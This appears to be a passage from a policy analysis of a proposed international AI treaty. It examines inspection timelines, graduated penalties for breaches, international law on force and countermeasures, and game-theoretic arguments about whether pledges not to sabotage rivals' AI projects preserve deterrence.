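Under both of MIRI's drafts, A begins a dispute by notifying B, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify the matter. If that doesn't settle it, A can take the case to the council and ask for a challenge inspection. B must give inspectors access within 24 hours of the council calling for one. MIRI started from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification, and thinks even five may be too long.

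Inspectors would arrive six days after the complaint if B used the full five days, the council approved the inspection at once and B let them in at the last permitted moment. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass MIRI's training cap in about seven hours. In six days it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the cap. A could cut the delay to 24 hours by requesting an inspection immediately, as the drafts seem to allow, but the cluster could still reach about 3.5 times the cap in that time.

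The timetable fits other limits much better. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about a month to exceed MIRI's cap, so if A noticed the run early, inspectors could arrive three weeks before that happened. With a cap of 10^27 operations, even the large cluster would need ten months. A pledge that combines a strict training cap with very large sites therefore needs either a faster judge or a way to pause the training run until the judge rules.

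The drafts' monitoring rules offer a possible solution. If the technical body can't confirm that the chips at a declared site are doing permitted work, the site has to shut down until the body can. MIRI includes this duty in its summary of the November agreement. A pledge could apply the same rule to any serious complaint. B would switch off the disputed chips within a few hours, and the parties would argue afterward about what the chips had been doing.

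A mistaken pause would cost B little compared with an attack. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, six idle days for 100,000 chips would cost about $29 million. Requiring A to pay if its complaint proved baseless would discourage it from using complaints to slow B down. A could also see within hours if B had refused to pause, without knowing anything about the computation inside, because a large data center that stays on keeps drawing power and giving off heat.

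The pause would work less well if B's customers or hospitals depended on the site, or if B believed that A was about to attack and wanted to finish a run first. B could prepare for the first problem by keeping essential services in separate buildings.

### Separating the facts from the response

Engineers are better placed than diplomats to decide whether a training run exceeded 10^24 operations, but governments have to decide how to respond. Dividing the work this way should make the factual findings less biased, but the inspection arrangements for Iraq and Iran both had such a division on paper. In 2003 Blair reached his own conclusion without citing the inspectors, and in 2025 Israel attacked before the IAEA board had reported Iran to the Security Council.

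The division protects B only if A promises not to attack unless the technical agency finds that B has broken a limit. Such a finding would not require A to attack, so governments could accept that B had cheated and still choose a milder response. That should make them less reluctant to admit the facts.

B could try to exploit this promise by keeping inspectors out so that they never had enough evidence for a finding. The agency therefore needs more than two possible verdicts. The IAEA board's resolution on Iran distinguished a failure to cooperate from an inability to verify that nobody had diverted nuclear material, and neither was a finding that Iran was building a bomb. An AI agency could likewise report that B had exceeded a limit, that B had obstructed an inspection, or that the evidence was inconclusive. If obstruction had its own consequences, such as a compulsory shutdown of the site,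 B would gain little by keeping inspectors out. A could not treat an inconclusive report as proof of a forbidden training run.

The agency's influence would make it a political target. Iran's ambassador called the September 2026 resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the IAEA's independence. Both A and B would try to place friendly experts in an agency whose finding could open the way to an attack. To limit this, they could each appoint a third of a panel and let those members choose the rest from other countries. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis, is similar, with three members from each country and three from elsewhere. Hostile governments can therefore accept a neutral deciding vote, but the tribunal deals with money and contracts, where a wrong decision does much less harm. Neutral experts on frontier AI may also be hard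 to find, since so much of the knowledge is in the United States and China.

A would probably insist on an exception for emergencies when waiting for the agency would mean acting too late. This could bring back the pretext problem, because A would decide what counted as an emergency. One safeguard would be to require A to lodge a cryptographic commitment to its evidence with the agency before attacking. Afterward, A would have to reveal the evidence to the reviewers, who could check that A had assembled it before the attack but would still have to judge whether it was any good.

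## What may follow a breach, and what the law allows

A breach finding could have any of three consequences. A's promise could lapse, ending the extra protection it gave B. A penalty could begin, such as a halt to chip sales. Or the finding could authorize A to attack. These are easy to confuse because a promise "not to attack while you comply" sounds like permission to attack once you stop complying.

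A's pledge can lapse without giving A a right to sabotage B's projects. If a man promises not to hit his neighbor as long as the neighbor's dog stays quiet, he doesn't gain a right to hit him when the dog barks, because the law already forbade it. International law likewise already forbids most of what A might do to B's data centers.

### A graduated response

Under MIRI's drafts, once the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues' list doesn't match these measures to kinds of breach or say when they should end. A pledge could specify both. The table applies one possible sequence of responses to the earlier example, with invented time limits.

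| Step | B forgot to declare a site that serves customers | B trained a model at twice the 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Query | B explains within five days | B explains within 24 hours and pauses the disputed chips |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit within a month | Inspectors visit within 24 hours |
| Time to correct | B has 30 days to amend its declaration | B stops the run at once and has 30 days to secure the model |
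| Suspension of benefits | Only if B misses the deadline | At once, for a fixed term |
| Limited action | None | The agency switches off the chips concerned, and can switch them back on |
| Restoration | When the declaration is correct | When the term is over, the model is secure and inspectors find no new breach |

Minor breaches need gentler treatment partly because B is almost certain to commit some. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have each state update its chip register at least every 90 days, listing the location, type and, where available, serial number of every chip in its large clusters. If B had a million such chips and recorded 99.9% of them correctly, each register would still have errors for about 1,000 chips, so a pledge that ended at the first mistake might end within three months.

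Harsh treatment of small breaches would also encourage large ones. Suppose A became almost as likely to attack over a clerical error as over a forbidden training run. Once B had made the error, it would have little more to lose by starting the run.

The September draft contains the beginnings of a milder rule, under which a state that discovers a training run above the cap must report it, halt it and get approval before resuming. But under the draft, a state that reports itself could still face Protective Actions. A pledge could treat a run that B reported and stopped as a minor breach, which would give B's government a reason to expose a company that had broken the limits without its knowledge.

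A's promise is harder to restore after a serious breach, because B would still have the model and perhaps copies of it. B might put the model under joint guard, and could also give up as much computing as it had gained by cheating. In the example, the excess was 10^27 operations, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to stand idle for about ten months. If nothing B did could restore A's promise, B would have little reason to correct the breach.

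### Penalties when nobody cheated

A might want to suspend benefits only when it is sure that B has cheated, but a well-known economic model shows why this can fail. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price might mean that someone has cheated or only that demand is weak.

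The firms can keep the cartel going by agreeing on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all start a price war by raising output for a fixed period, then return to the agreed limits. When the penalty is large enough, no firm gains by cheating. Price wars still break out when weak demand pushes the price below the trigger, even though the firms can work out that nobody has cheated. They have to raise output anyway, because if they forgave every low price that might have an innocent cause, each firm could cheat and blame demand.

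The same reasoning applies to A and B. Suppose the pledge gives B a steady monthly benefit, and cheating for a month would gain B an extra two months' worth of that benefit. As in the earlier example, A's monthly check raises an alarm 80% of the time if B cheats and 10% of the time if B complies. After each alarm, A suspends the benefit for *T* months and then restores it.

A compliant B would go ten months on average before a false alarm, so over the long run it would receive the benefit for 10 months out of every 10 + *T*. A suspension therefore costs B 10*T*/(10 + *T*) months of benefit, which is less than *T* because false alarms would have interrupted some of those months anyway. Cheating raises the chance of a suspension by 70 percentage points, so it doesn't pay if

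0.7 × 10*T*/(10 + *T*) ≥ 2.

The shortest suspension that meets this condition is four months. A permanent penalty is unnecessary, and each extra month would probably punish a B that had complied. Even with a four-month suspension, a B that never cheated would spend 29% of its time under penalty. If A waited for a second, independent check to confirm each alarm, four months would still be enough, and that share would fall to about 4%.

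Firms in Green and Porter's cartel model abandon their output limits during a price war, but A can't let B exceed its training limits for four months. A should therefore suspend only the benefits and keep the limits, the inspections and its promise not to attack in force. The calculation assumes that B complies during the suspension, so A would need to extend the penalty if it found a new breach. Every firm in the model also sees the same price and knows why a price war has begun, whereas if A acts on a secret report, B can't tell whether A is penalizing it in good faith. A power meter that both states can read would be a better trigger.

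Temporary penalties are too weak if B has enough to gain. With the single check, even a permanent suspension would not outweigh a gain worth more than seven months of benefit, because B would expect to lose the benefit within about ten months even if it complied. With two checks, a permanent suspension could outweigh a gain worth up to 63 months. If B believed that one forbidden model would make it the dominant power, probably no loss of trade would stop it, which is why some strategists turn to sabotage.

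### Why destroying a data center is different

If A destroyed a data center after every alarm, one that always complied would last ten months on average with the single check, or a little over eight years with two checks. At $30,000 per chip, a data center's 100,000 chips alone would cost $3 billion, about a hundred times the estimated cost of a six-day pause.

The more serious difficulty is that the two states could not return to their earlier position, as firms can return to their earlier output after a price war. A missile strike might kill people in B, give B a reason to retaliate and give it a strong motive to hide its next site. A would know this and might ignore an alarm that was only 77% likely to be right. Destruction is therefore a poor penalty when signals are noisy, and could be suitable only if A had nearly conclusive evidence.

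A switch works better as a repeated penalty. The November draft allows for chips that the Executive Council can turn off remotely if nobody can verify what the chips are doing, although the United States and China could each presumably veto this under the consensus rule. Scher and colleagues also mention several ways to discourage withdrawal. One is a mutual killswitch that would permanently disable the other side's chips, which has the same drawback as a bomb. Another is a hardware lock that needs continuing approval from several states. A could withhold its approval for four months and then restore it.

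B would have agreed to the lock in advance, so using it within the agreed terms would not be sabotage. Under Article 20 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, an act is not wrongful toward a state that has validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the articles. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

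### What the UN Charter forbids

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits members from "the threat or use of force" against other states. A missile strike on a data center is plainly a use of force. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack that corrupts a training run without physical damage is one too. A's promise would add the most protection against such cyberattacks, because B can't be confident that the Charter prohibits them.

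The article also forbids threats. If it would be unlawful for A to bomb a site in B for exceeding 10^27 operations, threatening to do so would probably be unlawful too. This complicates a bargain that combines a promise with a threat.

The UN Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions. Under the first, the Security Council can find a threat to the peace under Article 39, then order sanctions under Article 41 or authorize force under Article 42. This would be a lawful way to get permission to attack after a breach is found. But the United States and China are permanent members and could each veto the decision, so this is realistic only against other countries. The second exception is self-defense under Article 51, which MIRI's drafters rely on.

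### Countermeasures and suspended treaties

If B breaks a legal duty to A, A may respond with countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally break A's own duties to B. The International Law Commission (2001) sets out the limits in its commentary on the articles on state responsibility. Countermeasures must not involve force, and they must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Their purpose must be to get B to comply, not to punish it, and they must end once B has complied. A must normally first demand that B comply, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights before giving notice.

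A state that takes countermeasures also acts at its own risk. If A misread the evidence and B had complied, A would be the wrongdoer, even if its mistake was honest. This rule is stricter than the "credible evidence" standard in MIRI's drafts, under which A might be in the right even if the suspected project turned out to be harmless.

The law limits how a state may respond even to a real breach. When Hungary refused to complete its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty, but held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. In another dispute, France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US West Coast, and the United States responded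 by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal accepted the suspension, although it was somewhat harsher than what France had done.

These rules leave room for some responses between sanctions and bombing. After a proven breach, A might be able to justify a cyber operation that froze a forbidden training run and let B resume lawful work later. Deleting the data or burning out the chips would be much harder to justify. The site's location also matters, because B's breach doesn't excuse a wrong done to another country. To destroy an American data center in Mongolia, as Plan A envisages, China would need Mongolia's consent as well as America's.

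If the pledge is a treaty, A has a simpler option. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows one party to suspend or end a two-party treaty after the other commits a material breach. A material breach includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, so a training run at twice the cap would probably qualify and a few wrong serial numbers would not. A's promise could then lapse without authorizing an attack, because A would still owe B its duties under the Charter. According to the Commission's commentary, a state taking countermeasures must still meet its duties under any dispute procedure that covers the quarrel. That is a sensible rule for a pledge, because A and B need the procedure most after A has accused B of cheating.

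Sanctions are often simpler still, because a state needs no legal excuse for an unfriendly act that breaks none of its duties, such as ending voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. If A offers B benefits it doesn't already owe, it can later withdraw them without having to prove a legal breach.

### The draft's claim of self-defense

The first paragraph of Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and "longstanding precedent," and claims that self-defense may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence could quickly threaten everyone. But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that may arise later.

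The drafters' position is strongest in an extreme case. Suppose A had strong evidence that an AI in B would begin killing people within days and that B could not or would not stop it. It would be strange to read the Charter as requiring A to wait, and many governments would probably sympathize if A acted.

Article XII covers much more than that, because the September draft treats any unauthorized run above the training cap as an attempt at superintelligence. Even training an ordinary commercial model like DeepSeek-V3 would count as one. Most attacks the article permits would therefore be preventive rather than pre-emptive, and the self-defense claim is weakest for preventive attacks.

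The precedents in the draft's commentary are better evidence that states do such things than that the law allows them. The Security Council imposed the UN sanctions on Iran, and it does not need a right of self-defense to do so. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was a covert operation, and a state that hides an act can hardly claim it was exercising a right. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN inspectors, and they justified the bombing mainly by citing earlier Council resolutions. The commentary omits the closest precedent for a strike on an unfinished project, Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which counts against the draft's position. Israel called the attack self-defense, but the Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter.

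The draft also differs from the law on reporting. A state acting in self-defense must report to the Security Council immediately, but the draft lets an attacker delay its public statement until security permits. An attacker that delayed its statement could satisfy both rules only by informing the Council before the public.

The drafters might argue instead that members consented to Protective Actions by signing. Consent can make foreign military action lawful, as when a government invites another country's forces to help it. It is much less clear that a government can consent years ahead to a bombing it opposes when the time comes. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter duties prevail over any conflicting treaty. Consent also can't excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as one.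 Article XII also allows attacks on countries that never signed, and the drafters can't claim that those countries consented by signing.

Another possible excuse is necessity, which covers an act that is a state's only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril." A state can't plead necessity if it helped cause the danger, so a government whose own companies were racing to build superintelligence would have trouble using this excuse, even though it seems well suited to that danger. Necessity also doesn't excuse a breach of a peremptory norm.

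### When a declaration binds the state that makes it

A could also make its promise without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice considered cases that Australia and New Zealand had brought against France over its atmospheric nuclear tests. French leaders had announced that the tests would stop in several statements, including a presidential communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter, a press conference and a speech to the UN General Assembly. The Court treated the statements as a whole and held that they bound France, although no other state had promised anything in return.

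The International Law Commission (2006) drew on these judgments for a set of guiding principles. Under these principles, a public declaration, written or oral, can bind a state if it shows an intention to be bound, uses clear and specific terms, and comes from someone with authority, such as a head of government or foreign minister. If the scope of the promise is in doubt, interpreters should read it narrowly, so a promise about "AI data centers" might not cover their power stations.

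A could not withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the declaration's own terms, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. B would have a good case that the withdrawal was arbitrary if it had admitted inspectors and published the locations of its sites because of A's promise. But A might answer that a breakthrough in AI had fundamentally changed the circumstances, and in this field that will often be at least partly true. The declaration should therefore state which changes would allow A to withdraw and how much notice it must give.

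A's declaration would not create any duties for B unless B clearly accepted them. If A announced a cap of 10^27 operations and B ignored it, B would not have broken any legal duty to A, and A would have no right to take countermeasures. A could still suspend benefits it had no duty to provide. A would need B's signature or a matching declaration from B to make exceeding the limits legally wrongful.

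### Wording that reserves no right to attack

The pledge could separate the promise about force, which should not depend on B's compliance, from the promise about other sabotage, which can. One version might be:

> A will not use force against B's AI projects except as the UN Charter permits. While B keeps to the limits in Annex 1, A will also not disrupt those projects by covert or cyber means. If the agency finds a serious breach, A may suspend the benefits in Annex 2 and take countermeasures that international law allows, until B has corrected the breach. Neither a breach nor the end of this pledge creates a right to attack. Developing an AI system is not in itself an armed attack.

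The last sentence is there because A might otherwise accept the rest and then claim self-defense, as in Article XII. A could still defend itself if B used an AI system to attack it.

This wording would weaken A's threat. A could no longer point to a text in which B had accepted that a breach might lead to bombing, and A's allies would find an attack harder to support. B might reasonably conclude that A was less likely to attack, whether or not B complied. Under the earlier invented chances of attack, 70% if B cheated and 10% if it complied, B's loss from an attack had to be at least 1.7 times its gain from cheating to deter it. If the new wording cut those chances to 40% and 5%, B would be safer when it complied, but the loss would have to be at least 2.9 times the gain.

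A might accept a weaker threat more readily if B's chips had locks that stopped them from running without regular approval from both states. A could then stop a forbidden run at a declared site by withholding approval instead of using force, but the locks would not stop runs on chips that B had hidden or altered.

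## Whether the condition preserves deterrence

A needs B to stay within the limits, but a promise not to sabotage B's projects could weaken the threat that keeps B compliant. Whether it does depends on how B weighs cheating against complying.

As before, *q* is B's chance of being attacked if it cheats, *p* its chance if it complies, *L* its loss from an attack and *G* its gain from cheating. B does better to comply when (*q* − *p*) × *L*, the expected loss that cheating adds, is larger than *G*.

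*L* includes only what B would lose compared with complying and being left alone. If the limits forbid a training run, B would have to give it up to comply, so losing that run to sabotage adds nothing to *L*.

The table applies the formula to four arrangements. The numbers are invented, with *L* at 100 and *G* at 30.

| Arrangement | *q* | *p* | Expected cost of cheating | Does B comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
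| No pledge | 50% | 30% | 20 | No |
| Conditional pledge that B believes | 50% | 5% | 45 | Yes |
| Unconditional pledge | 5% | 5% | 0 | No |
| Conditional pledge with many false alarms | 50% | 25% | 25 | No |

Without a pledge, B thinks A might well attack even if B complies, so complying doesn't improve B's safety enough. If B believes a conditional pledge, complying does improve its safety enough, and the threat to attack if B cheats is unchanged. An unconditional pledge makes B just as safe when it complies, but also protects it equally if it cheats. In the last row, A's pledge is sincere, but its monitoring mistakes compliance for cheating so often that B is little better off than with no pledge. With *q* at 50%, B complies only if *p* is below 20%.

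These results assume that B keeps its gain even if A attacks, perhaps because a copy of the new model survives. If an attack always came in time to wipe out the gain, then with *q* at 50%, B could expect only half of the 30, and a loss of 20 or 25 would deter it. The unconditional pledge would still fail, but B would comply in the other three cases. So how much A needs the pledge depends partly on how well sabotage works, which strategists dispute.

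### Why a stronger threat may not help

A could instead try to widen the gap by making its threat more frightening. If *p* stayed at 30%, raising *q* from 50% to a little over 60% would deter B without any pledge.

But *p* may rise too. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable also make its promise of restraint harder to believe. If A moved missiles within range of B's data centers, B might raise its estimate of *q* to 70%. But B might also conclude that A wanted to destroy its AI industry whether or not it kept to the limits, and raise *p* to 45%. The gap would then be 25 points, which is still too small.

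The dilemma helps explain why powerful states are surprisingly bad at coercion. In the counts Pauly cites, American threats have worked between 18% and 31% of the time. The US government also seems to give assurances little thought, since its National Security Strategies contain on average 13 times as many threats as assurances.

An example from outside diplomacy is the WannaCry ransomware, which in 2017 locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to release each victim's data. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book. The threat was credible because the files were already locked, but victims had little reason to think that paying would unlock them. Some presumably also had backups, so the lack of assurance doesn't fully explain why so few paid.

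Pauly gives three reasons why a state might expect punishment even if it gives in, and all of them could apply to B. One is that A may have other demands backed by the same threat. If A also threatened B's data centers over a territorial dispute, B could keep every AI limit and still lose the data centers. A could address this by tying each demand to its own penalty, which would mean saying that it won't sabotage AI projects over anything except the AI limits.

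Another state might attack B even if A keeps its word. Suppose that a third state, C, has a 20% chance of attacking B's projects whatever B does, and that a second attack would do no further damage. B's total chance of being attacked becomes 24% if it complies with A's limits and 60% if it doesn't. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 36, which is still enough to deter B. If C's chance of attacking is above one in three, the gap is too small and the pledge fails even if A honors it. A would then have to bring C into the agreement or restrain it some other way.

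B may also fear that its concessions will reveal something new to A and invite further demands. Pauly's remedy is for the threatening state to share what it already knows. A could show B its list of suspected data centers before B declares its own, so B would know that declaring those sites would give A no new information. But B would also learn which sites A had missed.

The evidence for this comes mainly from South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, whose nuclear programs Pauly studied through archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. In bargaining with these states, doubts about the assurance were more often the obstacle than doubts about the threat. Four cases can't establish how often that happens in general. All four also involved compellence, because the threats were aimed at programs that already existed, and Pauly, like Schelling, thinks assurances are harder to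 believe in compellence than in deterrence. Pauly's policy brief *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* adds that compellence can undermine deterrence. A might therefore do better not to use one threat both to shut down B's existing projects and to prevent new ones.

### Experiments on whether people believe assurances

The table assumes that A can lower *p* without lowering *q*. An experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) offers some support for this. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refuses, China will harass American forces in the East China Sea.

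The researchers randomly varied two details. Each respondent read either that China was the stronger military power in the region or that the United States was. Each also read either that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam dividing another group of islands or that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to harass American forces if Washington refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if Washington gave in.

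Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but made the assurance less believable, by about 0.2 points, which is an example of Pauly's dilemma. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

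A reputation for restraint seems to do what A needs, lowering *p* without changing *q*. But the experiment tested the effect of a record of restraint, not of a promise. Every respondent read the same assurance from a fictional Chinese leader, and their answers varied with how China had treated Vietnam. No state has a record of keeping a pledge about AI sabotage, so B would have to judge A by how it had kept other agreements. China's power also had a larger effect on the threat than on the assurance, and respondents were less willing overall to resist a stronger China. Cebul and colleagues don't claim that this balance would hold in every crisis.

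A promise might also gain credibility if breaking it would harm the country that made it. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) tested whether breaking a promise damages a country's reputation, using a preregistered experiment with 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Respondents read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup could count as a breach of that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then said how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments.

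Learning of the broken commitment lowered respondents' belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share likely to believe them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16 points, and the share of believers fell by five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Takei designed this as a harder test than the earlier one, in which China also behaved more aggressively in the versions where it had broken its word. Here the buildup was the same in every version, so the difference came from the broken commitment.

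A would probably be B's rival, so the larger effect for China suggests that breaking the pledge would badly damage the credibility of A's later promises to B. Takei also asked about support for the country's policy, willingness to work with its government, and trust in its government and people, but only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and none showed that China lost more than Japan.

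The experiment also does not show that fear of this damage would make anyone believe the promise, a question Takei leaves open. The damage matters to A only if A expects to need B's trust later. If A thought B's next model would end A's status as a great power, it might be willing to sacrifice its reputation for honesty to stop that model.

A leader who backs down from a public threat might also suffer political damage at home, known as audience costs. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 1,404 Americans. People in the threatened country expected the other side's leader to suffer such damage, and expected it to be about as large for a dictator as for an elected leader. That suggests public statements by either Washington or Beijing could strengthen a threat. It is less certain that they would strengthen a promise of restraint.

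All these studies surveyed ordinary Americans about hypothetical events. A government deciding whether to expose its data centers to a rival would have intelligence agencies, more time and far more to lose. The direction of the effects may carry over, but the 13% is not a reliable estimate of how a government would behave.

### Delaying a project or stopping it

Even if a rival believes the pledge, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if sabotage would do enough damage. MIRI doubts that it would, because sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice a corrupted run, and they could restart from the last good copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware spread across many sites and owners would be harder to disable completely,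 and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power.

MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which people playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Cyberattacks and even missile strikes slowed both sides but never halted development. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and the outcome of such a game depends on what its designers assume about sabotage.

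The argument depends on the difference between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial makes a forbidden project likely to fail, while punishment makes B regret the project even if it succeeds. Sabotage that only delays B by a few months seems a weak deterrent if success could bring world domination. If sabotage can't reliably deny B the model, MIRI expects A to need threats against other things B values, perhaps outside AI, with a much greater risk of war.

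Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If A responded to B's project in rising steps, B would have to spend money and effort protecting its sites, leaving less for research. They also think AI hardware is more fragile than the critics suggest, because powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In their view, no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response, but they offer little evidence for this prediction about governments.

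A delay hurts B less the further ahead B is. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China only about six months behind the United States. With a lead that short, a six-month delay could wipe out everything the leader hoped to gain, as long as the other side kept working. A leader two years ahead would still be well ahead after the same delay. If the pledge is mutual, B's breach could also release A from its own limits, so A could use the delay to catch up. Sabotage would then hurt B more than the delay alone would, but only if A has a strong AI program of its own.

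Mazarr raises another doubt about A's ability to attack, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This seems to be a bigger obstacle to destroying a country's AI industry than to enforcing a cap on training. A may need to reach only a few sites to interrupt one forbidden run, though it would have to find the new sites if B moved the work.

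### When complying costs as much as being attacked

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different objection that would hold even if every attack succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that halting AI development would involve "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, since B would lose the program either way. *L* in the formula would then be close to zero, so B might as well try to build the forbidden model and hope that A missed it.

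Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should tie their threats to especially risky work, such as fully automated AI research, so that a rival turns to safer methods. They present this as a way to shape B's view of the risks. It also answers the objection about costs more fully than they say, because B has something to lose if complying lets it keep most of its AI industry.

Suppose B's AI industry would be worth 130 without any limits, and an attack would destroy all of it and nothing else. If the limits banned all AI work, *L* would be zero and *G* would be 130, so no threat would deter B from cheating. If they permitted half the value, *L* and *G* would both be 65. With the 45-point gap of a believed pledge, cheating would then cost B about 29, less than half of what it would gain. If the limits permitted 100 of the 130, cheating would cost B 45 and gain it 30, as in the table's second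 row. B would comply only if the limits left it at least about 70% of the value.

That percentage comes from invented numbers, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Each valuable activity that A permits increases what B would lose in an attack and reduces what B would gain by cheating. This favors a narrow limit on the most dangerous work over a broad ban, if A can tolerate everything else. Even MIRI's strict agreement would leave B something to protect, because people could keep using existing models.

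This is hard to combine with a measured response. In the original example, A promised to disable only the offending run and leave the rest of B's industry alone, so B would keep its permitted work even if A caught it cheating. Suppose B lost only the 10 it had spent on the run, and the attack always wiped out the gain. B would still cheat unless A stopped more than about three-quarters of forbidden runs.

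A could make up for its restraint with other penalties. If B also lost benefits worth 40 whenever A acted against it, *L* would be 50. With the table's probabilities of 50% and 5%, cheating would then raise B's expected loss by 22.5, more than its expected gain of 15, so B would comply. The benefits could include chip sales or access to another country's models. MIRI likewise suggests research into combining threats with shared benefits and credible assurances, and setting red lines earlier, around chip production or large concentrations of computing.

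Protecting B's industry has the opposite effect. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. If such measures cut *L* from 100 to 60, the believed pledge in the table would fail, because B would lose only 27 by cheating. That would be a problem for a state trying to enforce limits, but much less of one for a state that mainly wanted to discourage attacks.

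*G* can change too, and it depends heavily on B's beliefs about the technology. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Both countries are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks. If the risks seem larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

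The same consideration could also help keep B within the limits. If B thought its forbidden run had a 5% chance of causing a disaster whose harm to B would be 400, the expected harm would be 20, and *G* would fall from 30 to 10. B would then stay within the limits even without a pledge, as in the table's first row. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, but a government that trusted its own engineers to keep control might not subtract this expected harm.

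### Whether A would carry out the threat

B may also doubt that A would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think AI sabotage lacks a clear red line, good visibility, reliable attribution of attacks, and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three features are uncertain because a state might not be able to retaliate after an AI-enabled attack, its sabotage might fail, and it could lose control of its own AI, whereas nuclear weapons don't launch on their own.

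Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison unfair. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM they threaten to disrupt a project before it becomes dangerous. A doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike in order to spoil a training run, and B may fear sabotage even if it could never prove who did it. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked without clearly meeting many of its supposed requirements.

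A's promise depends on attribution, although they are right that its threat doesn't. If B's training run failed mysteriously, B would need to know whether A had broken its word, C had attacked, or the hardware had failed. A could exploit this by secretly sabotaging lawful projects while claiming to respect the pledge. Even if A kept its word, B might blame it for an ordinary fault. So poor attribution raises B's estimate of *p*, whatever it does to *q*.

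A more serious worry is that B could deter A from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If such warnings protect the US power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, they might also protect an American data center. China might then choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

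Good monitoring would not solve this. Suppose A uses the single check described earlier, which detects 80% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where B complies. Suppose also that A is willing to attack after only 60% of alarms, and that half of its attacks succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then 24% if B cheats and 3% if it complies. If *L* is 100, cheating raises B's expected loss by 21, which is less than its gain of 30, so B still has reason to cheat even though it is fairly safe if it complies.

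Wildeford and Delaney also note that governments now treat large training runs as normal and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a bid for total dominance. An agreed limit might change attitudes sooner than argument would. If B had signed a cap and then exceeded it, other governments would find it harder to call the run normal, even if they still opposed a strike.

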